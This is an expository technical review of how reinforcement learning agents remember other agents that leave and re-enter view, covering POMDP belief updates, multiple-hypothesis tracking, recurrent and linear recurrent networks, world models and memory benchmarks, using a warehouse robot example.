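# Memory for Agents That Leave and Re-enter View in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning

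## Why an agent that leaves view has to be remembered

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that chooses its next action based on what it has observed, to increase the total reward over time. Many of these agents work among others, such as a warehouse robot among staff or a driverless car among pedestrians. They see only part of their surroundings, and the others keep leaving their view and returning.

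Researchers disagree about what kind of memory an agent needs to keep track of other agents that leave its view. Some use one learned vector that the agent updates at every step. Others have the agent store and search its past observations, keep a separate record for each of the other agents, or run a model in which the unseen part of the world keeps moving. All of these approaches address the same problem, which a single scene can illustrate.

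A robot moves boxes in a warehouse. A human colleague walks behind a long shelf with an exit at either end, and the robot will soon have to drive past one of those exits. Its camera now shows only the shelf, as it would if the colleague had gone home. The robot is the viewing agent, the learner whose limited view and memory are in question. The colleague is a hidden agent, one that exists but is out of view or behind something. The hidden interval runs from when the robot last sees the colleague to when the colleague comes back into view.

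### A state the camera cannot show

Researchers usually model such a scene as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which observations reveal only part of the state that determines what happens next. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it with six parts. Three are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′. An observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′. A reward function scores each action in each state. In the warehouse, the state includes the colleague's position whether or not the camera can see it. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities for the next state, so earlier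 states give no further information about it.

A camera image of a shelf can look the same whether a colleague is at the left exit, at the right exit, or nowhere in the building. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) calls this perceptual aliasing, where one view corresponds to many situations that may each require a different action. A robot that chooses actions from its latest image alone does the same thing in all of them. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps a little, because a robot that always acts the same way in places that look alike can get stuck in a loop. But to act well, the robot needs to remember what it has seen and done.

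Ideally, that memory holds the belief state, which is the probability distribution over possible world states given everything the robot has observed and done so far. Once the robot has the correct belief state, nothing else in its past would improve its predictions or its expected reward. But it needs the whole distribution. Suppose the colleague is at the left exit with probability 0.55 and at the right exit with probability 0.45. If the robot remembers only the likelier exit, it will drive past the right exit at full speed, whereas if it remembers both probabilities, it can slow down, or roll forward a metre and look.

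Working memory here means information that an agent keeps and revises within an episode (one run of the task) to guide its current actions. Its network's trained weights hold general regularities, such as the fact that people who go behind this shelf usually come out near the packing bench. Working memory has to hold the fact that this colleague turned left nine seconds ago, because that happened after training ended. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, using terms from neuroscience. They use "declarative memory" for facts kept within one episode of one environment, and "procedural memory" for skills carried across episodes or environments.

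A world model is a learned model that predicts future states or observations from past ones and actions. In a POMDP, it approximates the transition and observation functions.

### Why the last few frames are not enough

The simplest memory is a window. The policy receives only the last m observations and actions. When the observations are images, practitioners call this frame stacking.

Suppose the colleague steps behind the shelf and the robot glimpses them through a gap, turning left in one history and right in another. In both histories, the robot and the colleague then wait for m steps, during which the robot sees only the unchanging shelf. The right exit is now the safe one in the first history, and the left exit is safe in the second. The last m observations and actions are identical, so a policy that uses only those must pick the left exit with the same probability p in both histories.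 It is therefore correct with probability 1 − p in the first and p in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so no choice of p is optimal in both. A longer window has the same problem if the colleague waits longer.

The argument applies only when a colleague stays hidden for longer than the window and their old position still matters. Many problems don't meet both conditions. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies the class of POMDPs in which the last m steps are always enough to work out the hidden state. For that class, the number of samples needed for learning grows exponentially with m but not with the length of the task, so learning can be feasible when m is small. A few frames show how fast a flying ball is moving, but someone can stay behind a shelf indefinitely, so no fixed number of frames is always enough to work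 out their position.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, ask for less than exact decoding and bound what the window costs. They assume that every state has a chance of at least α of coming next, whatever the present state and action, and that every observation has a chance of at least β in every state. With S states and ρ = Sαβ, the window's share of the lost reward is at most

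$$\frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where γ, a number below 1, is the factor that discounts later rewards. The loss shrinks geometrically with m because a state that mixes this quickly soon makes old observations worthless. The colleague breaks the mixing condition. Nobody crosses a warehouse in one step, so α is zero, ρ is zero, and the bound no longer falls as the window grows. (A bound that stops falling is no proof that windows fail; the two histories above supply that.) Widening the window also costs data. The training run in their guarantee grows with (A/β)^(2m), where A is the number of actions, so with four actions and β = 0.1 each extra step multiplies this factor by 1,600.

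How long an old sighting stays useful depends on how the hidden agent moves. Suppose the colleague switches ends of the shelf with probability q at each step. After k steps, the chance that the colleague is at the original end is ½ + ½(1 − 2q)^k. If q = 0.2, that chance is 50.3% after ten steps, and the robot may as well forget the sighting. If q = 0.01, it is still 68% after fifty steps.

The memory does not have to be large. One bit, set to "left" or "right" at the glimpse and unchanged afterwards, is enough to tell the two histories apart for every m. *My Brain is Full* (2013) distinguishes a finite memory that records the last k observations from a free finite memory, which the agent updates by whatever rule serves the task. The argument above rules out recording recent frames as a general solution, but it does not rule out free memory. A recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size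 vector at every step, is a learned free memory.

Cherepanov and colleagues define the correlation horizon as the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it. Comparing it with an agent's context length K, the number of past steps the agent can process at once, shows whether the agent needs memory beyond its context. If the colleague's turn occupies two steps starting at step 10, and the robot must choose an exit at step 60, the horizon by their formula is 60 − 10 − 2 + 1 = 49. A robot that stacks four frames needs memory beyond its context to use that event, but a transformer, a network that attends over a stored stretch of its past, does not if the stretch is 64 steps long. An experiment whose hidden intervals all fit inside the agent's context therefore gives no evidence about longer memory, even if the agent scores well.

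### An empty view is evidence

A robot that knows the transition and observation functions can compute its belief state step by step. From the old belief b, the action a and the new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum predicts the new state by moving the old probability to the states the world may have changed to. The factor O then multiplies each state's probability by how likely the observation is in that state, including when the observation is that nothing is there. The denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

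Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is unsure of its own position in a row of four cells. The third cell is a goal that the agent would recognise, and the other three look alike. The agent starts with probability one third on each of those three. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. After one attempt to move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities from west to east are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, although it has seen nothing distinctive.

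A robot searching for a colleague behind a shelf might divide the space into four cells, each with a 0.25 probability of containing the colleague. It then looks into two cells and finds both empty. If its camera never misses a person and the colleague has not moved, the probability for those two cells drops to zero, and rescaling raises the other two from 0.25 to 0.5 each. A memory that changes only when the robot detects someone loses the evidence from the empty cells.

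Real detectors sometimes miss people. When a scan fails to detect a target, engineers who track ships and aircraft multiply the probability of each possible position by one more factor, 1 − p_D, where p_D is the chance that the sensor would have detected a target there. Chong, Mori and Reid set out this factor in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). With p_D = 0.9 in the two visited cells and zero in the others, the visited cells become unlikely but remain possible, with weights of 0.025 each against 0.25 for each of the others. The four weights rescale to about 0.045, 0.045, 0.455 and 0.455.

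Failing to see the colleague also makes it more likely that they have left the building. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for each of four cells and 0.2 for the colleague having left. If a perfect camera shows that two cells are empty, the two unchecked cells and the possibility that the colleague has left each have a probability of one third. The robot's confidence that the colleague is gone has risen from 20% to 33%, although it never observed the door.

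### How a colleague differs from a box

A box behind the shelf stays put or moves as physics dictates. A colleague chooses. The belief update then needs a further ingredient, a model of the other agent's policy. Write u for the colleague's action and π(u | s) for the probability that the colleague takes it in state s:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{u} \pi(u \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, u)\; O(o \mid s', a, u)$$

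The symbol ∝ stands for the rescaling. The policy model π predicts what the colleague will try to do. The transition model T, which now takes both agents' actions, gives the chance that the attempt succeeds. The observation likelihood O weights each outcome by how well it fits what the robot then sees or fails to see.

The four cells are numbered from left to right, and the robot last saw the colleague in cell 2, carrying a parcel for a packing bench on the left. The policy model assigns probability 0.8 to a step left and 0.2 to a step right. In the transition model, a step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the colleague in place. After one unseen step, the belief is 0.72 on cell 1, 0.10 on cell 2 and 0.18 on cell 3. The robot then looks through a gap at cell 3 and sees nobody, with a camera that misses a person there one time in ten. This reduces the weight of cell 3 to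 0.018, and rescaling gives 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02. The parcel made the robot more confident in cell 1, because a robot with the same camera that did not know what parcels are for would have started from 0.45 on either side.

An ordinary POMDP can include another agent only as noise in the transition function. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) use a small game to show what this loses. A tiger sits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which locates the growl correctly 85% of the time. A second player may open a door unseen, after which the tiger's position is random again. Suppose this happens on one turn in five. If the first player treats it as background noise, then after two growls from the left the tiger is there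 with probability 0.95. Suppose the first player also listens for creaking doors, with the 90% accuracy that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume. If there is no creak with the second growl, the other player has probably not opened a door, and the probability rises to 0.97. This raises the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door from about 4.8 to 6.6. An agent that treats the other player as a fixed noise rate also cannot revise its model of that player, however long they play.

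Hidden agents can also react. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that one agent can alter another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes, so the viewing agent has to estimate what the hidden agent has noticed. Their framework, *interactive POMDPs*, includes in the state a model of the other agent, which may contain that agent's beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes an update in which the agent predicts the other's action in order to predict the physical world, and also anticipates what the other will observe and how that will change the other's beliefs. If the robot sounds its horn, a colleague behind the shelf may stop short of the exit, so π should shift towards waiting unless the colleague is wearing ear protection.

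The colleague may also have beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a chosen depth l. With M candidate models at each level, the robot solves on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and a depth of three. Few warehouses need that depth, but a memory that stores only the colleague's last position cannot represent even the first level, the robot's beliefs about what the colleague believes.

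### Four demands on the memory

The robot in this scene has four separate tasks. *Retention* is keeping what it last knew about a hidden agent, such as that a colleague exists, went left and was wearing a grey jacket. *Updating* is revising that knowledge while the agent is hidden or when new evidence contradicts it. *Re-identification* is deciding that a person now in view is a particular person seen before. *Adding or removing individuals* is necessary because strangers come in through the loading door and colleagues go home.

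Object permanence, a term from the study of infants, means representing a thing as still existing while it cannot be perceived. It is the core of retention, but a robot that has it can still make other errors. One robot may remember the colleague but keep the estimated position fixed at cell 2, and then collide with the colleague at the exit. Another may estimate two people's positions well but swap their names. A third may treat each returning colleague as a new person and never close the old record, so it keeps steering around people who left the aisle long ago.

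Re-identification is worth doing only if individuals differ in a way that affects the robot's reward. If everybody behind the shelf behaves alike, the robot needs only their positions. But if A is going to the packing bench and B is about to cross the robot's path, the robot has to identify which of them has just stepped out.

### Two look-alikes

Let A and B wear the same uniform, and let both vanish behind the shelving at the same moment. After k steps one person emerges, 3 cells from where A vanished and 5 cells from where B did. Either was equally likely to come out. Take each person's displacement to be normally distributed with a variance of 1 per step, so that it is k after k steps. The odds that the person is A are the ratio of two normal densities:

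$$\frac{\exp(-3^2/2k)}{\exp(-5^2/2k)} = \exp(8/k)$$

After 4 steps the odds are 7.4 to 1, and the robot can be 88% sure of A. After 16 steps it can be 62% sure, and after 64 steps 53%, which is barely better than a coin toss. The robot still remembers exactly where each person vanished, but by then those positions barely help it tell the two people apart.

A cue from appearance, such as gait, stays useful for longer than position does. Suppose the emerging person's gait favours A by 9 to 1, independently of position. Multiplying the odds at 16 steps gives 9 × 1.65, or about 14.8 to 1, which raises confidence from 62% to about 94%. At 64 steps, the same cue still gives 91%. Gait does not become less certain with time as position does, though it can change when someone carries a heavy load. The robot therefore benefits from having stored how A walked before it needed that information.

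The decision also determines what the robot believes about the person it cannot see. If it decides that A has come out, it also concludes that B is still hidden, near where B vanished. If it has mistaken B for A, it attaches everything it had learned about each person to the other, so both records are false. Tracking engineers call this error an identity switch.

### Keeping several answers open

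The general problem is data association, which means matching current detections to remembered individuals while allowing that a detection may be new and a remembered individual may still be hidden. *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (2013) describes how tracking systems usually divide this work. A fast test discards plainly impossible pairings, a slower and more accurate calculation scores the rest, and a separate procedure starts records for new targets and prunes old ones. The review by Chong, Mori and Reid assigns separate likelihoods to detections of known targets, detections of new targets, false alarms, and known targets that go undetected. After a long absence, a detection is more likely to be classed as new, because the density for each remembered individual has spread out while the density of newcomers has stayed the same.

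If n hidden agents all return together, the robot can match them to its n records in n! ways, which is 6 for three agents, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. This assumes that every hidden agent returns and no new agents appear. If any detection may be a newcomer and any remembered agent may still be hidden, five records and five detections allow 1,546 possibilities. Each of these branches again with every later round of detections.

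Donald Reid, an engineer at Lockheed, published the classical answer in 1979. In Chong and Reid (2024), *Donald Reid, Interviewed by Chee-Yee Chong, March 2024*, he describes the idea as delaying the association decision by maintaining several hypotheses. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps a list of complete explanations, each of which assigns every detection so far to an individual or to a false alarm. When new detections arrive, it extends each explanation in every permitted way and recomputes the probabilities. Chong, Mori and Reid trace the appeal of this approach to ocean surveillance, where contacts with ships were sparse and position alone seldom settled which ship was which, so it helped to wait for a more informative observation.

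The look-alikes show why it helps to delay the decision. At 16 steps, a tracker that must choose immediately picks A and is wrong 38% of the time. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both possibilities, with a probability of 62% for A and 38% for B. If the person then turns round and the gait favours B by 9 to 1, the odds for A fall from 1.65 to 1.65/9, which is a probability of 15%. The multiple-hypothesis tracker switches to B and reverses everything it had inferred about the person still hidden. The committed tracker can't correct its identity switch because it has already discarded B.

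Lawrence Stone, in the same Journal of Advances in Information Fusion issue, shows that the method yields the exact Bayesian answer. The belief about the whole scene is a weighted mixture,

$$p(s \mid y) = \sum_{h} \alpha(h \mid y)\; p(s \mid h, y),$$

where y is all the data, h runs over the explanations, and α is the probability of each. The main condition is that detections arrive in scans, within which each individual produces at most one detection and no detection comes from two individuals. Stone does not need the individuals to move independently for this result. Independence matters for the cost. With it, and with detections that depend on one individual at a time, each explanation splits into a separate small calculation per individual. Colleagues who step aside for one another in a narrow aisle spoil that split.

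The exact method is impractical because the number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of detections. Working systems drop the improbable ones, merge those that have become similar, and treat groups of individuals who never come near each other as separate problems. *Distributed Data Association in Smart Camera Networks via Dual Decomposition* (2015) reports how such pruning can affect running time and accuracy when people walk between cameras whose views do not overlap, a setting close to the warehouse. The tracker kept only the ten most likely explanations at each step, but it still needed 3,620 seconds for one experiment, and its F-measure, a score that combines precision and recall, dropped to 74.29%. Better algorithms have let trackers keep more explanations. *Scaling Data Association for Hypothesis-Oriented MHT* (2019) disputes the common view that Reid's original formulation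 scales badly, and in a simple test its faster implementation could keep enough extra explanations to make tracking clearly more accurate.

Engineers who build such a tracker supply its motion model, its detection probabilities and the rate at which new targets appear. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts with none of these, and it also has no model of its teammates' policies. Murphy judges it very difficult to learn a POMDP's parameters from experience, and no easier to then update the belief or compute a policy from it. Most learning agents therefore carry an approximation of the belief state, and their designers have to choose its form.

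## The view that one learned recurrent state is enough

One option is to leave the form of the memory to training. The agent carries a single vector of numbers, its recurrent state, which a network updates at every step. The designers don't specify that the vector should represent colleagues, positions or identities. On this view, if remembering who is behind the shelf earns reward, training will lead the network to store what the robot needs in the vector.

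### A belief state learned from reward

The argument rests on a likeness between two updates:

$$b_t = f(b_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\qquad h_t = u_\theta(h_{t-1};\, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The equation on the left is the exact belief update, where f is Bayes' rule. In the equation on the right, a recurrent network u with trained weights θ computes its state h from its previous state, the last action and the new observation. Since a correct belief is all the robot needs from its past, a network that closely imitated f could act well.

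The learned state can leave out whatever has no effect on reward. It also doesn't depend on what kind of thing is hidden. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) state in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* that, in principle, a memory that compresses past observations and actions can resolve every form of partial observability.

The approach entered deep reinforcement learning through Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward of each available action. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) added recurrence to that network, which brought its estimates closer to those it would make from the full state. Later work favoured algorithms specialised for particular kinds of POMDP, which usually scored higher. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov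 (2021) showed that much of that advantage came from comparison with carelessly built recurrent baselines. With a well-chosen architecture and settings, their plain recurrent agent learned faster and reached higher final scores than the specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments.

High scores do not show what the vector contains. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five types of recurrent network on tasks for which they could compute the correct belief or approximate it with particles. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the recurrent state, which is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other.

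One task was the T-maze, where the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and must turn in the matching direction at the far end. With a 50-cell corridor, the belief can carry at most 6.67 bits, and the best networks captured about 6.5 of them. No network below 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. During training, the recurrent state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the drifting ones.

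This is the best direct evidence for the view, but its tasks had no second agent. The hidden variables were the agent's own position or heading and a cue that never changed. Discarding irrelevant variables is also a disadvantage for a robot whose job may change. During training, a colleague who never crosses the robot's path is much like one of the drifting variables. If the robot later has to follow that colleague, its network may no longer keep the information it needs.

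### What happens to a last known position

The most common recurrent network in this literature is the gated recurrent unit (GRU):

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first line computes a candidate state h̃, and the second mixes it with the old state. The reset gate r sets how much of the old state enters the candidate, and the update gate z sets how much of the candidate replaces the old state. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them at each step from the observation and the old state.

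Suppose one entry of h stores the colleague's last position along the shelf, and the candidate for that entry stays at zero while the colleague is hidden. With a constant update gate z, (1 − z)^k of the stored value remains after k steps. If z is 0.05, 28% remains after 25 steps and 0.6% after 100. If z is 0.01, 78% remains after 25 steps and 37% after 100. Keeping 90% for 100 steps requires a z of about 0.001.

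A GRU can also hold information with its gate half open, if the candidate keeps rebuilding it. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, construct such an entry for a proof about how networks forget their starting state. With both gates at ½ and a recurrent weight of 4, it follows

$$w_t = \tfrac12 w_{t-1} + \tfrac12\tanh(2w_{t-1}).$$

Any positive starting value settles at about 0.96 and any negative one at about −0.96, so this entry could store "left exit" or "right exit" for as long as the colleague stays hidden. It would lose how far along the shelf the colleague was, because every position on the left ends up at the same number.

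The linear recurrent unit (LRU), introduced by Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, drops the gates:

$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t, \qquad \lambda_j = \exp\!\big(-e^{\nu_j} + i\varphi_j\big)$$

B is a weight matrix for the input. Λ is a diagonal matrix, so each entry of the state has its own complex multiplier λ. The size of λ, which is always below 1, sets how fast the entry decays, and its angle φ sets how far the entry rotates per step. With a size of 0.95, 28% of the entry's magnitude remains after 25 steps, the same fraction that a GRU keeps with a gate of 0.05. But the LRU's multipliers are the same at every step, so a sighting fades at the same rate whatever follows it, whereas a GRU can close its gate while the camera shows only the shelf and open it when somebody appears.

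In exchange, the LRU is fast to train. Two consecutive steps equal one step with multiplier Λ² and input ΛBo₁ + Bo₂, so a computer can combine steps in parallel, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. A GRU has to compute its steps in order because each gate depends on the previous state.

### Holding a position is not moving it

If the colleague walks at 1.2 metres per second and the robot's camera takes five images per second, the colleague will be six metres further on after 25 hidden steps, or five seconds. A memory that kept the last seen position perfectly would be wrong by that distance.

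A recurrent network has no separate prediction step like the one in the exact belief update, so it must learn one inside u. While the colleague is hidden and the robot waits, the image stays the same, so the network repeatedly applies the same function to its own state. For the estimate to stay useful, that function has to model the colleague's movement. The network must have stored the colleague's heading and speed, then shift the estimated position at every step, stop shifting it when the colleague would have reached the packing bench, and represent increasing uncertainty along the way. No image corrects the estimate until the colleague reappears or the robot sees an empty stretch of floor.

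A nearly closed gate protects a stored position but also makes it hard to move. In a GRU, one step changes an entry by z(h̃ − h), where z is the gate, h̃ the candidate and h the current value. To advance a position by 0.02 with a gate of 0.05, the candidate must be 0.4 ahead of the current value. The tanh function keeps candidates below 1, so the entry can't advance by the full 0.02 once it passes 0.6. Opening the gate wide removes this limit, but the candidate must then reproduce the whole position accurately at every step.

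An LRU can update some estimates by rotation. If a guard walks a circuit every 40 steps, a state entry that rotates by 9° per step can track the guard while he is out of sight. No fixed rotation can track a colleague who turns back because the aisle is blocked. Either network could instead store the last seen position, the speed and the time since the sighting, and later layers could compute the current position when it is needed for a decision. This moves the prediction out of the recurrence, but the network still has to learn it during training.

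### Why a late reward teaches nothing about what to store

Training has to connect a reward with whatever the network stored long before it. The standard method, backpropagation through time, runs the chain rule backwards through every intermediate state. For a loss L at step t and a state at an earlier step k,

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\prod_{j=k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}.$$

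Each step back along a GRU's direct path from old state to new multiplies the gradient by 1 − z, so the gradient decays at the same rate as the stored memory. With a gate of 0.05, 28% of the gradient remains after 25 steps. *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) explains that in simple recurrent networks without gates, the gradient almost always shrinks exponentially.

Running the product over a whole episode takes a lot of computer memory, so practitioners cut experience into segments and stop the calculation at each cut. The recurrent state carries over into the next segment, but training treats it as a constant there, so the learning signal doesn't reach earlier steps. Suppose the robot glimpses the colleague turning left at step 10, chooses an exit at step 60, and trains on segments of 32 steps. The choice falls in the second segment, which begins at step 33. A penalty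 for a near-collision at step 60 can change how the network preserves or uses what its state holds from step 33 onwards, but it can't change what the network wrote at step 10.

A learning signal can cross a cut only indirectly, through the estimates of future reward that many algorithms also learn. The estimate just after a cut serves as a training target for the steps before it. This can affect what the network stores at step 10 only if some trace of the glimpse happens to survive to step 33. The estimate can then come to depend on that trace, and training on the earlier segment can strengthen the memory of the glimpse.

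Current work uses segments that are short for a warehouse. Jeen and colleagues use a GRU with a context of 32 steps. Wang and colleagues collect 128 steps at a time on most of their tasks, which is under 26 seconds at five images per second. A worker who stops behind a shelf to answer the phone can easily stay hidden for longer than that.

### The same state inside a world model

The recurrent state also forms the core of many world models. *Dream to Recall* (2025) calls one design, the recurrent state-space model, the dominant architecture. It is the basis of Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and then train their policy on sequences the model generates. Each step has a deterministic part h and a random part x:

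$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad x_t \sim q(x \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat x_t \sim p(x \mid h_t)$$

The function f contains a GRU. When the agent has an image o, it draws x from q, which uses o. When it imagines, it draws x from p, which uses only h. The model is trained to reconstruct images and rewards from its state and to make p agree with q, so h must hold what the model needs to predict the next image.

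For a hidden colleague, this has two advantages over learning from reward alone. Drawing from p is an explicit prediction step, and if the colleague unexpectedly steps out at the left exit, that counts as a prediction error even if no reward depended on it. However, the memory is still one vector for the whole scene, and training still cuts experience into segments. *Dream to Recall* also warns that errors often compound when a model runs for long on its own predictions.

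*Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (Samsami, Zholus and colleagues, 2024) addresses long sequences with an agent called Recall to Imagine, which adds state-space models, linear recurrences in the same family as the LRU, to the third version of Dreamer. The model processes training sequences in parallel and switches to step-by-step recurrence when it imagines. This makes long training sequences faster to process, so when another agent reappears after a long absence, its last sighting is more likely to fall in the same segment.

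### Recurrent networks that nobody trained

Training through time is difficult, so Wang and colleagues tested agents without it. They initialised GRUs and LRUs at random, froze them, and trained only the parts around the recurrence: the input layers, a small "mixer" layer after each recurrent unit, and the output layers that choose actions. This cut the number of trainable parameters by 47% to 70%.

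In MemoryChain, the purest memory test, the agent sees one bit, then only zeros for a set delay, and must then recall the bit. Over five seeds (runs with different random starts), trained LRUs answered perfectly at delays of up to 512 steps, frozen LRUs at up to 256, and both trained and frozen GRUs at up to 128. Average returns on the other benchmarks were as follows.

| Benchmark | Settings | Seeds | LRU, trained / frozen | GRU, trained / frozen |
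|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPGym (card games, Minesweeper, pole balancing) | 18 | 10 | 0.458 / 0.464 | 0.435 / 0.386 |
| MuJoCo Playground (simulated bodies with position or velocity hidden) | 7 | 10 | 831.9 / 791.8 | 842.8 / 772.9 |
| POPGym Arcade (games seen as images) | 4 | 5 | 0.624 / 0.694 | 0.676 / 0.643 |

Freezing hurt the GRU most. In the hard version of the pole-balancing task without added noise, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.70. With only velocities visible, its score for swinging a ball into a cup fell from 970 to 677, and the standard deviation across seeds was so large (467) that some runs probably failed outright. For a running "cheetah" with only positions visible, the score fell from 900 to 680. The frozen LRU's lead on the Arcade games may be partly due to tuning, because the frozen networks there started with a learning rate six times that of the trained ones.

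The choice of equation sometimes mattered far more than training. On the medium version of a POPGym task where the agent must recall the card shown a fixed number of steps ago, the frozen LRU scored 0.98 and the trained GRU −0.39. On the medium version of a task where it must recall the first card, the trained GRU scored 0.66, the frozen GRU 0.40 and the trained LRU −0.50. This pattern fits the equations, since the LRU's fixed rates of decay and rotation suit a fixed lag, and the GRU has a gate that can close after the first card to preserve it.

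A simpler memory helps to explain why random recurrence works at all. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a running average of past observations:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, y_t$$

Here z is the memory trace rather than a gate, y is the observation, and λ is a fixed forgetting factor. The trace amounts to an LRU whose multipliers all equal λ, with nothing to train. Eberhard and colleagues prove that if λ is a rational number between 0 and 1 and the observation vectors are linearly independent, any two different finite histories give different traces, so the trace loses no information.

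The differences between traces can be tiny, though. If two histories differ only in what the agent saw 50 steps ago, and each kind of observation has its own entry in y, their traces lie √2(1 − λ)λ⁵⁰ apart. This is 0.0007 for λ = 0.9 and 0.010 for λ = 0.98. In AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025), Eberhard compares reading the distant past to zooming in on the space of traces, and learning is feasible only if the agent does not have to zoom in too far. In the T-maze, a trace that decays slowly makes learning feasible. The complexity of the functions the agent must learn grows exponentially with corridor length for windows, but only polynomially for traces. With four possible observations and a corridor of 20 cells, the growth terms are 4²⁰ (about a trillion) for windows and 20³ (8,000) for traces.

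Eberhard and colleagues then trained agents on the T-maze with 50 seeds, and the traces beat frame stacking in long corridors. But they had set λ from the corridor's length, and a robot doesn't know in advance how long another agent will stay hidden. A large random network removes the need to choose λ because it contains many decay rates at once, and the trained layers can learn to use the ones that help.

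These results suggest that retention may be the easy part of the problem, since an untrained recurrence can carry an input for hundreds of steps. But MemoryChain fills its delay with zeros, whereas a robot's camera keeps feeding images of forklifts and other people into the vector that holds the memory. The tasks also leave the harder job of updating that memory largely untested, because none of them has a second agent that moves while out of sight.

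Counting is closer to updating, because each event has to change the stored value by the right amount. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj in which agents with frozen recurrent networks, including GRUs, failed at two counting tasks and at judging which side of a corridor had more towers. Decay makes such tasks harder. If the stored value is multiplied by 0.95 at each step, two events from 25 steps ago add up to 0.55, less than a single new event. A robot that needs to know how many people are still behind the shelf has the same difficulty.

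The failure may not be general. On an Arcade game that involves counting, Wang and colleagues' agents scored 0.30 and 0.26 with frozen recurrence and 0.27 and 0.31 with trained recurrence, so training it made no consistent difference. Their agents also had trained mixers, and freezing those too cut the frozen LRU's POPGym average from 0.464 to 0.392.

### Telling memory apart from other gains

Three of the 18 POPGym settings are versions of a game in which the agent guesses whether the next card is higher or lower. In all three, a network with no memory scored about 0.50, and so did every recurrent agent, so these settings can't show whether one memory is better than another. A higher score from a recurrent agent doesn't prove that its memory is better either, since the added layers may help for reasons unrelated to memory.

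Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, check whether a task is "memory improvable" by training two agents. One gets the ordinary observations and no memory, which gives a floor, and the other gets more of the state, which gives a ceiling. They keep the learning algorithm, network size and other general settings as equal as they can. If there is a gap between the two agents' performance, the task qualifies, and an agent that closes part of the gap is probably doing so by remembering.

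In their version of Battleship, for example, the agent fires at a 10 × 10 board and learns only whether its last shot hit. A record of all previous hits and misses would contain everything that a perfect memory could, so play based on that record is a fair upper limit on the agent's performance. An agent that could see the ships would set a higher limit that memory alone couldn't reach.

Some familiar tasks fail the check. In tests with two simulated walking bodies, recurrent agents that saw only positions did better than memoryless agents that saw the full state. No memory can recover more than the full state, so the recurrent networks must have had some other advantage. Tao and colleagues also found that results changed with network width and the number of parallel environments, so they recommend such settings for each task in their benchmark, POBAX. Over 30 seeds, all three memory-based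 algorithms they tried scored between the floor and the ceiling. One of the three used attention over past steps instead of a single recurrent state.

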